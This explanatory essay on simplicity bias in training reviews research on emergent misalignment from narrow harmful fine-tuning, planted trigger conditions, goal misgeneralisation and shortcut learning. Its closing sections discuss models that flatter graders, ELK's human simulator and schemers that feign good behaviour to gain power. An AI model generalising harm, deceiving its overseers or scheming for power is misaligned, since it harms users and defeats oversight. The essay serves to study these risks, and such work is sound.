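The closest evidence on whether a trained model picks a general rule over a conditional one, when both fit the training data, comes from emergent misalignment. This is when a language model fine-tuned on harmful behaviour in one narrow field becomes harmful in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning chat models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

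### The condition that training dropped

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions unrelated to medicine were misaligned.

The 6,000 examples rule out "give good advice about everything". They fit both "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" and "give bad advice about everything". The second of these rules is shorter because it has no condition.

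The researchers struggled to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. They first tried mixing the bad medical advice with good advice in other fields. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Broad misalignment disappeared at a dilution of one to twelve, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow behaviour.

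What worked was an extra term in the training objective:

loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence from the original model in other fields.

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only if they are identical. To compute it, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as parallel ones in fields such as finance. With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Some models trained with a smaller β also seemed to have no general misalignment, but showed it when the researchers scaled up their learned weight changes.

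The KL term isn't a complexity penalty. It tells the model how to behave outside medicine, which the medical examples don't.

Soligo and Turner's team then compared the two outcomes in three set-ups, each of which changed a single layer of the model. One added a fixed vector to the layer's activations, and the others used weight updates of rank 1 and rank 32.

| | Bad about everything | Bad only about medicine |
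|---|---|---|
| Loss on the medical examples | lower | higher, even at its best scaling |
| Size of the weight change at its best scaling | smaller | usually larger |
| Rise in loss when noise is added to the change | slower | faster |
| KL divergence from the original model | about twice as large | smaller |

They also took models that behaved badly only on medical questions, removed the KL term and continued training. The models went back to behaving badly on every topic.

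The norm of the weight change is only a rough guide to complexity, but here an L2 penalty on it would have favoured the broadly harmful model, as ordinary training did. A penalty on the change in behaviour would have disfavoured that model, because the broad solution changed the model's answers more, even on medical questions.

The same preference for short rules is supposed to delete "except on one date". Deleting that condition makes the system safe because the condition is what allows the harm. In the medical case, the condition kept the harm within one field, so deleting it let the harm spread. If the training data force a model to do some harm, a preference for short rules favours doing it everywhere.

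### A cost in fit

However, the two rules did not fit the medical examples equally well, so simplicity may not explain why training favoured the unconditional rule. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests that the model's "if medical" test sometimes gives the wrong result. A model that gives bad answers to every question doesn't need this test. When a conditional model misclassifies a medical question as non-medical, it assigns a very low probability to the bad answer, which greatly increases the cross-entropy loss.

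Suppose, for illustration, that the broad model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on every medical question. The conditional model does the same when its test works, but gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01 when the test fails. Each failure then adds log₂(0.9 / 0.01) ≈ 6.5 bits to the encoding of the answers. If the test fails on 1% of the 6,000 examples, the conditional model needs about 390 more bits than the broad model to encode the answers, whereas stating the condition might take 20.

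The conditional model also needs extra bits when its test is uncertain but doesn't fail outright. Another commenter gives the example of a pain in the jaw, which could be medical or dental. If the model is 95% sure that each question is medical and hedges accordingly, its probability for the bad answer falls from 0.9 to about 0.86. This adds only 0.07 bits per question, but about 440 bits over 6,000 questions.

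Critics in the same discussion reply that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that a model in doubt could treat the question as medical, which would not lead it to give answers such as inviting Hitler to dinner. The misfire explanation predicts that the narrow model should be less confident in bad advice the less medical a question looks, but the post doesn't report a test of this.

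The researchers trained the narrow model with an extra KL term in its objective. Extra terms usually raise the loss on everything else, so the KL term may explain the narrow model's higher loss on medical examples. The reversion is harder to explain this way, because once the KL term was removed, training could have reduced the loss by improving the "if medical" test, but it returned to the broad solution instead.

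In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without forcing one. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate to push training out of its current solution. No run produced a model that behaved clearly better on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with the result for medical advice, but changing the schedule is a fairly gentle way to search for a different solution.

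Owain Evans, who worked on the original discovery, prefers an explanation based on character. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he describes fine-tuning as a search for a personality that would produce the training examples. Hardly anyone in the pretraining text sabotages code but is otherwise honest and kind, so a generally malicious character is more probable.

This is still an argument from simplicity, in which the description language comes from the model's earlier training. If only one in a thousand of the characters who sabotage code is good in every other way, describing that character takes about ten more bits than describing a generally bad one. Evans says that nobody has a full explanation yet, and that neural networks can generally learn very specific behaviours.

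### How far the harm spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal activations to measure how far each of 822 user prompts was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts further from the data drew less harmful answers, so "bad about everything" overstates what these models learn. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

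The method partly explains why this correlation is so strong. The researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Still, the pattern held across many layers, and models that were merely told to be evil didn't show it consistently.

Li and colleagues also question whether every harmful data set activates the same concept of "being bad". In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Rewriting training examples from advice into code, or the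 reverse, while keeping their content the same cut misalignment by about half on average.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that the effect was highly sensitive to small features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the apparent cure depended largely on the length of the responses.

The rule these models learn seems to have a soft boundary, with their answers becoming less harmful as the subject and format move away from the examples. A verbal rule such as "bad advice, if medical" doesn't naturally capture this gradual change, so its length may be a poor measure of the complexity of what a network has learned.

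### Harmful data mixed with normal data

In practice, the harmful examples that get into training are usually a small part of a large data set. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Evans's group, tested the effect of training on such data.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Recipes for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were normal. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. The researchers then added a maritime detail to each question:

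| Question | Misaligned answers, standard version | Misaligned answers, maritime version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| What to do when bored on a road trip (or a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
| Which historical figures to invite to a dinner party (or a seafood dinner party) | 0% | 1.4% |

The model had generalised from poisoning food to other harm, such as suggesting that the user steal cargo from ships, and from fish recipes to anything connected with the sea. But its harmful behaviour stayed within topics connected with the sea, whereas the models trained only on bad medical advice also behaved harmfully outside medicine.

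A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues told it to write its answer inside a Python template, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations worked much better, but the template still raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41%.

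Description length explains the boundary fairly well. Each normal meat recipe contradicts "be harmful everywhere", and with 1% label noise, four such contradictions are enough to justify adding a 20-bit condition. The poisonous recipes contradict "be helpful everywhere", so the conditional rule gives a shorter total description than either general rule. This rule makes an exception to the behaviour the trainers would normally want, and the data support it so strongly that only a very strong penalty would remove it.

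The same calculation gives the wrong prediction for the mixtures of medical advice. Five-sixths of the examples were good advice in other fields, far more than enough to justify an "if medical" condition, yet the model became broadly misaligned. The two teams used different models and fine-tuning methods, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

The conditions that models learn can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant", so that the insecure code would seem to come from the instruction and not from the assistant's own character. The model then behaved far better when it was given no instruction. But harmless instructions, such as one to be a maximally truth-seeking AI, brought the misalignment back, although they had no such effect on the original model. Models can also learn a condition that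 somebody planted on purpose, such as a formatting instruction that accompanies every example of the unwanted behaviour.

### How many exceptions a rule survives

Exceptions can also be scattered, with nothing to indicate where they will occur. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed a limit on how many of these a learner can tolerate, called the Tolerance Principle. A rule that covers N different cases survives only if the number of exceptions is at most

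N / ln N.

For 16 cases the limit is 5.8, and for 10,000 it is about 1,086, or 11% of the cases. Yang derives the limit from processing time instead of description length. He assumes that a speaker checks the known exceptions before applying the rule, so memorising every case is quicker when there are too many exceptions. In an earlier experiment with 16 sentences, 14-month-old infants learned a word-order rule when five sentences broke it but not when six did, as the principle predicts.

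Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested the principle on BabyBERTa, a small Transformer designed to learn from about as much language as a child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences of invented words. Sentences that followed the rule repeated three words with the first two swapped (ABC BAC), while exceptions swapped the last two (ABC ACB). They then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the rule's word order than to an order it had never seen. A second experiment used strings of sixteen binary digits, with the rule that the first digit is 1.

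Neither experiment showed a significant drop in accuracy at the limit. Accuracy declined gradually as exceptions became more common, and many models did well with more exceptions than the principle allows. Repeating the same examples also helped, whereas on Yang's account only the number of different examples should matter.

The gradual decline suggests that small networks have no threshold number of exceptions at which they switch from keeping the rule intact to abandoning it. It doesn't show that they learned the exceptions as a separate clause, since nothing in a sentence predicted whether it would break the rule. In the binary task, a model that had learned the proportions perfectly would have preferred strings beginning with 1 until half the examples were exceptions, so some of the decline must reflect incomplete learning.

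Friedman and colleagues also found that the binary rule took a few hundred examples to learn, while the word-order rule took thousands. The binary rule is therefore simpler in the prequential sense too.

### Exceptions that no example supports

In all these experiments, the data contained examples of the unwanted behaviour, whereas the purple-hair worry is about an exception that no example supports. A short search found no direct test of whether networks develop such arbitrary exceptions. A test would involve training many networks, with and without a complexity penalty, on data that lack some feature, then introducing the feature and counting how often the networks break the rule.

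*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) uses the nearest design, called partial exposure, to separate learners that follow a rule from learners that go by resemblance. Suppose a system is allowed to knock over statues but not people. Its training data include statues with purple hair, statues with brown hair and people with brown hair. It is then tested on a person with purple hair. A learner that follows the shortest rule ignores hair and leaves the person alone. A learner that goes by resemblance could treat the person either way, because the person shares one feature with the purple-haired statues and one with the brown-haired people.

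*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) ran this kind of test on Transformers with artificial data. The models followed the short rule when they had learned the examples through training, but went by resemblance when the examples were only in the prompt. The training result is mildly reassuring about purple hair. However, the data in this design include the unusual feature, on the statues, and so provide evidence that it makes no difference. There is no such evidence for a future date, because it never appears in the data.

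Gaps in the data can also cause plain errors. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add pairs of numbers below 100. When they held back pairs at random, it was always right. When they removed a block of 441 neighbouring pairs around 50 + 50, it failed on sums in the middle of the block, although it had been trained on over 95% of pairs. With a much smaller block it made no errors. The model failed because it relied on nearby examples, which were missing in the middle of the block, and not because it had learned the longer rule "add, except near 50".

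In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) had small Transformers predict a row of binary cells, where each cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of cells in its group of three are 1. There are eight possible groups, and Gray never showed the models the correct output for one of them. Changing any single cell reverses the output, so a model that guessed from the most similar groups would get the missing one wrong.

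The models had an indirect clue about the missing group, because they predicted several steps ahead and a mistake on that group spoiled later predictions that training checked. Even so, only 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing output in the first round of training. Longer training on the groups that had failed succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. In a related task with a larger neighbourhood, all ten runs succeeded with the indirect clue and none succeeded without it. Without the clue, accuracy on the missing groups was about the same as always guessing their most common output. The short rule was available in every case, but the models did not extend it to the missing groups without some signal from the data.

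Resemblance and the short rule usually give the same result for people with purple hair, since the most similar people in the data have hair of other colours and the system should not harm them either. The results could differ if, say, the only purple-haired figures in the data were enemies in video games.

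## Experiments where the simplest rule is the wrong one

Researchers have tested shortcut rules much more directly than arbitrary exceptions, because shortcuts are easy to set up. The experimenter picks a feature that always appears with the right answer in training, separates the two at test time and checks which one the system follows.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was exactly what the trainers wanted the agents to do. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

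The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The obstacles varied widely across the 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the end. In further runs, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, and the agents missed it much less often at test time. Moving it in more levels helped further. Since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, the researchers also estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin must have influenced them somewhat.

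The unintended behaviour was harder to remove in a maze version of the experiment. Agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but the agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

A few levels that expose a shortcut hardly change the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training which only roughly maximises this average can produce the wrong goal, and shows this happening in grid-world games with randomly varied levels. Methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

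### Is running right simpler than fetching a coin?

In CoinRun, "run right" is a shortcut rule only if it is shorter than "fetch the coin", and nobody has measured the description length of either rule. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" and describes the first as much simpler. But the intended rule is just "pick up the coin", which in English is no longer than "go to the end of the level".

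The difference is clearer when the rules are described in terms of pixels and button presses. An agent that fetches coins has to recognise a coin against many backgrounds and steer towards it, while an agent that runs right can press the same button most of the time. Langosco and colleagues say only that moving right appears easier for the agent to learn. The forum post predicts that agents will usually adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because more settings of the weights produce it, but it describes this as a guess and includes no experiments. A commenter suspects that the order in which an agent learns things matters more.

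It is also hard to tell exactly which short rule an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents had one output that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the actions followed "move right" while the estimates followed "reach the wall", although the two outputs shared most of their network.

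In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring the matching colour to the matching shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Here, shape usually had more influence than colour. Both features identify the target in training, and "yellow" and "line" are one word each, so description length in English doesn't help predict which feature an agent will learn.

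Brown and Young also trained agents on one goal and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, swapping the stages could change the final preferences substantially. Description length alone can't explain this, because the total length of a rule and its corrections doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

### Birds on the wrong background

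In CoinRun, the shortcut fitted every training level. Shortcuts in real data sets usually fit most examples but fail on a few, so learning a different rule can reduce the training error. Whether training produces that rule instead of the shortcut depends partly on the complexity penalty.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

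The researchers divided the images into four groups by type of bird and background. They trained some networks to minimise the average loss over all images, as usual, and others to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. For each objective, they tried the standard L2 penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, and one 10,000 times stronger.

| Training objective | L2 coefficient | Average test accuracy | Test accuracy on the worst group |
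|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0001 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Average loss | 1 | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Loss on the worst group | 0.0001 | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Loss on the worst group | 1 | 96.6% | 84.6% |

With ordinary training, the stronger penalty cut accuracy on the worst group by almost two-thirds but lowered average accuracy by less than two percentage points, so a trainer who looked only at the average would hardly have noticed.

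With the standard penalty, the networks could fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. With the strong penalty they couldn't, so some errors were unavoidable. Ordinary training sacrificed accuracy on the rare group, which fell to 35.7% even on the training images. If that group was the 56 waterbirds on land, the network got about 36 of them wrong, which is less than 1% of the training set. Training on the worst group prevented this, and the network got at least 97.5% of the training images right in every group.

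Experiments on telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities gave similar results. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. A strong L2 penalty lowered accuracy on the worst group from 41.1% to 37.8% under ordinary training but raised it from 41.1% to 86.7% under worst-group training. The penalty didn't help on a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" were the shortcut.

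Worst-group training works only if the trainers already suspect the shortcut, since they have to sort the training images by background. The data must also contain some waterbirds on land.

L2 is a poor measure of description length, so these results don't show what an ideal complexity penalty would do. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) illustrates the difference by comparing ordinary gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more similar rates. In the paper's experiments, a single pixel in images of handwritten digits predicted the label during training but was unreliable afterwards. Models trained with gradient descent did better than those trained with Muon when the pixel was faint, because they relied mainly on the digit, but did worse when it was bright, because they relied mainly on the pixel. The rule "look at this pixel" takes about the same number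 of bits in both cases, but a bright pixel can affect the output through smaller weights, just as a strongly active purple-hair feature can.

### Why more data can help or hurt

Marty and colleagues have a theory of when a learner will prefer a shortcut. They start from two-part coding and average over possible data sets of N examples. Leaving out the bits that even a perfect predictor would need, the expected cost of a rule is

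L + N × D.

L is the length of the rule in bits. D is its excess loss, the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using the rule's predictions instead of the true probabilities. On a graph of L + DN against N, each rule is a straight line that starts at height L and has slope D.

They consider three candidate models, which in the bird task would be the following:

- The spurious model looks only at the background. It has a low L and a high D.
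- The robust model looks at the bird. Both its L and its D are moderate.
- The Bayes-optimal model uses everything in the image, including clues to where the photograph came from. It has a high L and the lowest possible D.

Clues to a photograph's source improve predictions because the link between background and bird varies between sources. For example, a model that recognises a photographer's camera could learn how reliably that photographer's backgrounds predict the bird. It would be more accurate than the robust model on photographs from the same sources, but could fail on photographs from a new source.

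The spurious model costs least when N is small. As N grows, the robust model overtakes it at a threshold that Marty and colleagues call N_min. The Bayes-optimal model overtakes the robust model at a second threshold, N_max. Setting the costs equal gives

N_min = (L_robust − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_robust),

N_max = (L_Bayes − L_robust) / (D_robust − D_Bayes).

Suppose the trainee cashier from the earlier example learns from several colleagues, who each depart from the age rule in their own way. One sells wine to regular customers at seventeen, and another turns away anybody who looks nervous. The trainee could learn to refuse customers in school uniform, to refuse everyone under eighteen, or to copy the habits of whichever colleague is on duty.

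| Rule | L | D | Cost after 100 customers | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School uniform | 20 | 0.10 | **30** | 120 | 1,020 | 10,020 |
| Under eighteen | 60 | 0.02 | 62 | **80** | **260** | 2,060 |
| Each colleague's habits | 560 | 0 | 560 | 560 | 560 | **560** |

Here N_min is 40 / 0.08 = 500 customers and N_max is 500 / 0.02 = 25,000. A trainee who sees between 500 and 25,000 customers learns the intended rule. After 100,000 customers, the trainee has learned a rule that predicts the colleagues perfectly but gives no guidance when a new colleague takes over.

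A complexity penalty with weight λ changes the cost to λL + N × D. Dividing by λ gives L + (N/λ) × D, which is the original cost with N/λ customers instead of N. Making the penalty ten times stronger therefore has the same effect on the choice of rule as having a tenth of the data. In the example, the intended rule wins whenever N/λ is between 500 and 25,000:

- With 100,000 customers, λ = 1 selects the colleagues' habits. Any λ between 4 and 200 selects the intended rule, and a larger one selects the uniform rule.
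- With 100 customers, λ = 1 already selects the uniform rule. The trainers would have to weaken the penalty to below 0.2 to get the intended rule.

A complexity penalty protects only against rules that are longer than the intended one. If designers don't know whether the unwanted rule is longer or shorter, they can't tell whether to raise or lower the penalty's weight, λ.

There may also be no value of λ that selects the intended rule. If the colleagues' habits took only 65 bits to describe, the uniform rule would have the lowest penalised loss for up to 450 customers, and the habits rule would have the lowest beyond that. The intended rule would not be selected at any λ, however much data of this kind the trainers collected.

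The purple-hair exception and the CoinRun shortcut are extreme cases of the same formulas. Both fit the training data as well as the intended rule does, so N_max is infinite for the exception and N_min is infinite for the shortcut. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels gives the shortcut some excess loss, which makes N_min finite.

Worst-group training lowers N_min in a similar way. Suppose the uniform rule's extra bits all come from teenagers out of uniform, and the trainers count each of them ten times. The rule's D rises from 0.1 to about 1, and N_min falls from 500 to about 41. If the intended rule gets those teenagers right, N_max doesn't change, so the trainers can use a stronger penalty without selecting the shortcut. This would explain why a strong L2 penalty hurt Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary networks but helped those trained on the worst group.

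### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether a digit was five or above. Each digit was red or green, and the images came from two artificial sources. In one source, red went with high digits and green with low ones. In the other, the colours were reversed.

In the first test, 75% of the images came from one source, so colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always predicted it. Networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on shape when they had more.

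The second test drew equally from the two sources, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so the shape matched the label only 85% of the time. They then added a watermark of 32 black or white pixels down the right-hand edge of each image. Each source had its own set of 50 watermarks. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify the source and combine it with the colour to predict every label correctly, including the flipped ones.

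As the amount of data grew, the networks relied increasingly on the shape of the digit, then switched to the watermarks. A network trained on the largest data sets would fail on digits from a third source, even though it had seen the most correctly drawn digits.

To predict where the switches would happen, the researchers needed L and D for each feature. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, estimated L by prequential coding, and then measured those networks' loss on the original task. To find the actual switches, they trained ordinary networks on data sets of many sizes, shuffled one feature at a time in the test images, and recorded how far accuracy fell.

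Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When colour was less reliable, the networks stopped using it sooner. They started using the watermarks sooner when more labels were flipped, and later when there were more watermarks to memorise. The formulas predict all three effects. The main difference was that the networks switched gradually and used two features at once near the switching point, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

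The correlation is impressive, but prequential length measures how quickly a network learns a feature. So the experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it prefers when several are available. It doesn't show that networks prefer short rules in any language people would choose. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the features were unusually easy to separate. All the networks trained with the same weak L2 penalty, so nobody has checked experimentally that a stronger penalty moves the switching points as less data would.

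Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a network learn complicated solutions from less data, because the pretrained network already contains part of what those solutions require. If the network already recognises birds, the robust model has a lower L, so N_min falls. But a network that has learned to recognise cameras or photographers also needs fewer bits for the Bayes-optimal model, which could lower N_max.

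### How the best amount of simplicity varies

Two studies from 2025 changed the strength of the simplicity bias itself. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) worked with CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They made the activation functions smoother, which makes a network less sensitive to fine detail relative to broad patterns, and treated this as a stronger simplicity bias. The table shows the accuracy of one ResNet-50 after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

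| Test | Original activation | Smoother activation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| New images, CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2% | 92.3% |
| New images, CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Images altered by a strong adversarial attack (PGD) | 41.2% | 26.6% |

The stronger bias slightly improved performance on new photographs but badly reduced it on adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has slightly changed to cause a mistake. Chang and colleagues explain that classifying such images correctly requires a more complicated boundary between the categories.

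On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera photographs, the best setting was less smooth. Mild smoothing raised a larger network's score on out-of-distribution images from 27.5 to 30.9, but slightly more smoothing lowered it to 27.8. The smaller network's score hardly changed. None of these tests deliberately broke a shortcut, so the gains show only that a stronger simplicity bias can help when new images differ moderately from the training images.

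*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* used an algorithm to design activation functions. For each task, the algorithm repeatedly trained a small network and adjusted its activation function to improve accuracy on held-out examples. For image classification, it produced functions very close to those people already use, and accuracy barely improved. The usual simplicity bias therefore seems about right for these tasks.

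The preference for simple functions was too strong for several other tasks. When networks had to output the digit in a house-number photograph as a single number instead of choosing among ten categories, a new activation function raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1%. Across 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder, a single new activation function raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. The networks that did better had usually learned more complex functions.

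The researchers measured complexity by how much a network's output goes up and down on a straight path between two examples. Adding two numbers and taking the remainder on division by 13 is complex by this measure, because the output climbs to 12, drops to 0 and climbs again, yet it can be written as a one-line program. The poor results on such tasks count against the kind of simplicity that standard networks are biased towards, and a penalty on program length might well have helped.

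The same study also tested shortcuts, using images that each combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. During training, both indicated the right category. Standard networks relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. A custom activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph. But to design it, the researchers had to use held-out images on which the digit was misleading, so they needed to know which feature they wanted the networks to use. With enough training, these networks still went back to relying mainly on the digit.

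## Whether the intended values have a short description

A complexity penalty selects the intended rule only if no other rule that fits the training data is shorter. In the experiments with coins and birds, the researchers knew that a shortcut existed because they had put it there. For an intended rule like "act in accordance with human values", nobody knows whether a shorter rule would do equally well in training.

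Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) uses Ajeya Cotra's analogy, which introduces the main candidates. A child inherits a large company and must choose someone to run it. Saints want to help the child. Sycophants want to please the child, so they make the company look healthy whether or not it is. Schemers want the company for their own purposes and behave well until they control it. All three might do equally well in an interview.

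### Doing what the graders approve of

Language models learn partly from human feedback. People grade a model's answers, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. The rule "do what the graders approve of" fits this data as well as any rule can, because the data consists of their grades, while "be honest and helpful" fits only where the graders reward honesty and helpfulness.

The approval rule also seems short, since it refers to a single thing, whereas human values include honesty, kindness, fairness and ways of trading them off. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) finds it plausible that human feedback will give models a motive close to "human approval", even before they understand how their training works.

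"Approve" is a short description only for a reader who already knows what people approve of. A program that predicted the graders' verdicts from scratch would have to encode their knowledge, tastes and blind spots, along with most of their values, so the approval rule written out in full is probably longer than the intended one. A system that already has a model of people can refer to approval in a few bits, and probably to honesty as well.

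However, if the graders make predictable mistakes, MDL can select the approval rule even when it is longer than the intended rule. Suppose they compare 10,000 pairs of answers and wrongly prefer the more flattering answer in 200 of them. The approval rule predicts every verdict, while the intended rule needs a list of 200 exceptions. That list takes about 1,400 bits, so MDL selects the approval rule unless it is more than 1,400 bits longer than the intended rule. With ten times as many pairs and the same share of mistakes, the list takes about 14,000 bits.

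A stronger penalty can help if the approval rule is longer than the intended rule. If it is 500 bits longer, any λ above about 2.8 selects the intended rule. If the approval rule is shorter, it also fits the data better, so no λ selects the intended rule.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center, describes a related problem. A model predicts what a set of cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever really happens. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the footage doesn't show it. The trainers therefore want a second component, a reporter, that uses the model's internal state to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. They train the reporter on situations that people can judge correctly.

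At least two reporters fit this training data perfectly. The direct translator turns what the predictor represents into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and answers with that. If a thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

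ARC represents what the predictor and the person know as two Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the human simulator translates only the observations from one net to the other, then reasons within the human's net, which may be much simpler than the predictor's. The direct translator also has to match up everything behind the observations, which can take a very long program if the predictor's concepts are unlike human ones.

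Suppose, using invented figures, that the direct translator is 0.1% as long as the predictor and the human simulator is always a million bits long. For a predictor of 100 million bits, the translator takes 100,000 bits and is the shorter reporter. For a predictor of 10 billion bits, the translator takes 10 million bits, so a complexity penalty favours the simulator. The penalty would therefore work only on weak systems.

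The assumption that the simulator has a fixed length is doubtful. ARC's trainers would have AI assistants to help them judge difficult cases, so a simulator would have to imitate both the people and their assistants. The assistants improve with more computation, which makes the simulator longer. The translator's length may also have a limit. If the predictor's "knowledge" includes only what it uses to make good predictions, a translator might need no more bits than the predictor itself, plus an amount that depends on the human's net. That limit is too loose to show that the translator is shorter, because a translator as long as the predictor could still be far longer than the simulator. A predictor that has learned from footage of people may also contain a model of how they reason, which a simulator could use with little added length.

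Other penalties have a similar problem. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator uses only the footage. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers then vary as much as the designers want but are no more truthful. ARC argues that if the original simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this version is too.

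### Another goal, with good behaviour in training

A schemer pursues a goal of its own and behaves well in training because it expects to gain power that way. It behaves the same in training as a system with the intended goal, so Hubinger concludes in a talk that which of the two emerges depends on the inductive bias. Hubinger distinguishes a world where similar training runs all converge on the same simple solution from one where the result depends on the path training takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards the first, partly because Mingard and colleagues found that training resembles random sampling. But copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised in completely different ways.

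If training does converge on the simplest solution, schemers may have an advantage. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, sets out Hubinger's version of the argument, which divides a system's complexity into three parts:

complexity = world model + optimisation procedure + goal.

The first two parts are assumed equal for all systems, so only the goals differ. A system that behaves well for its own sake needs the goal that the trainers specified, or one closely tied to it, and that may take many bits. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because most of them give it a reason to gain power. Training can therefore choose the shortest of these. According to *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, Hubinger concludes that deceptive systems are simpler than aligned ones, though slower. (The counting argument that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*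 attacks relies on how many such goals there are, not on how short the shortest one is.)

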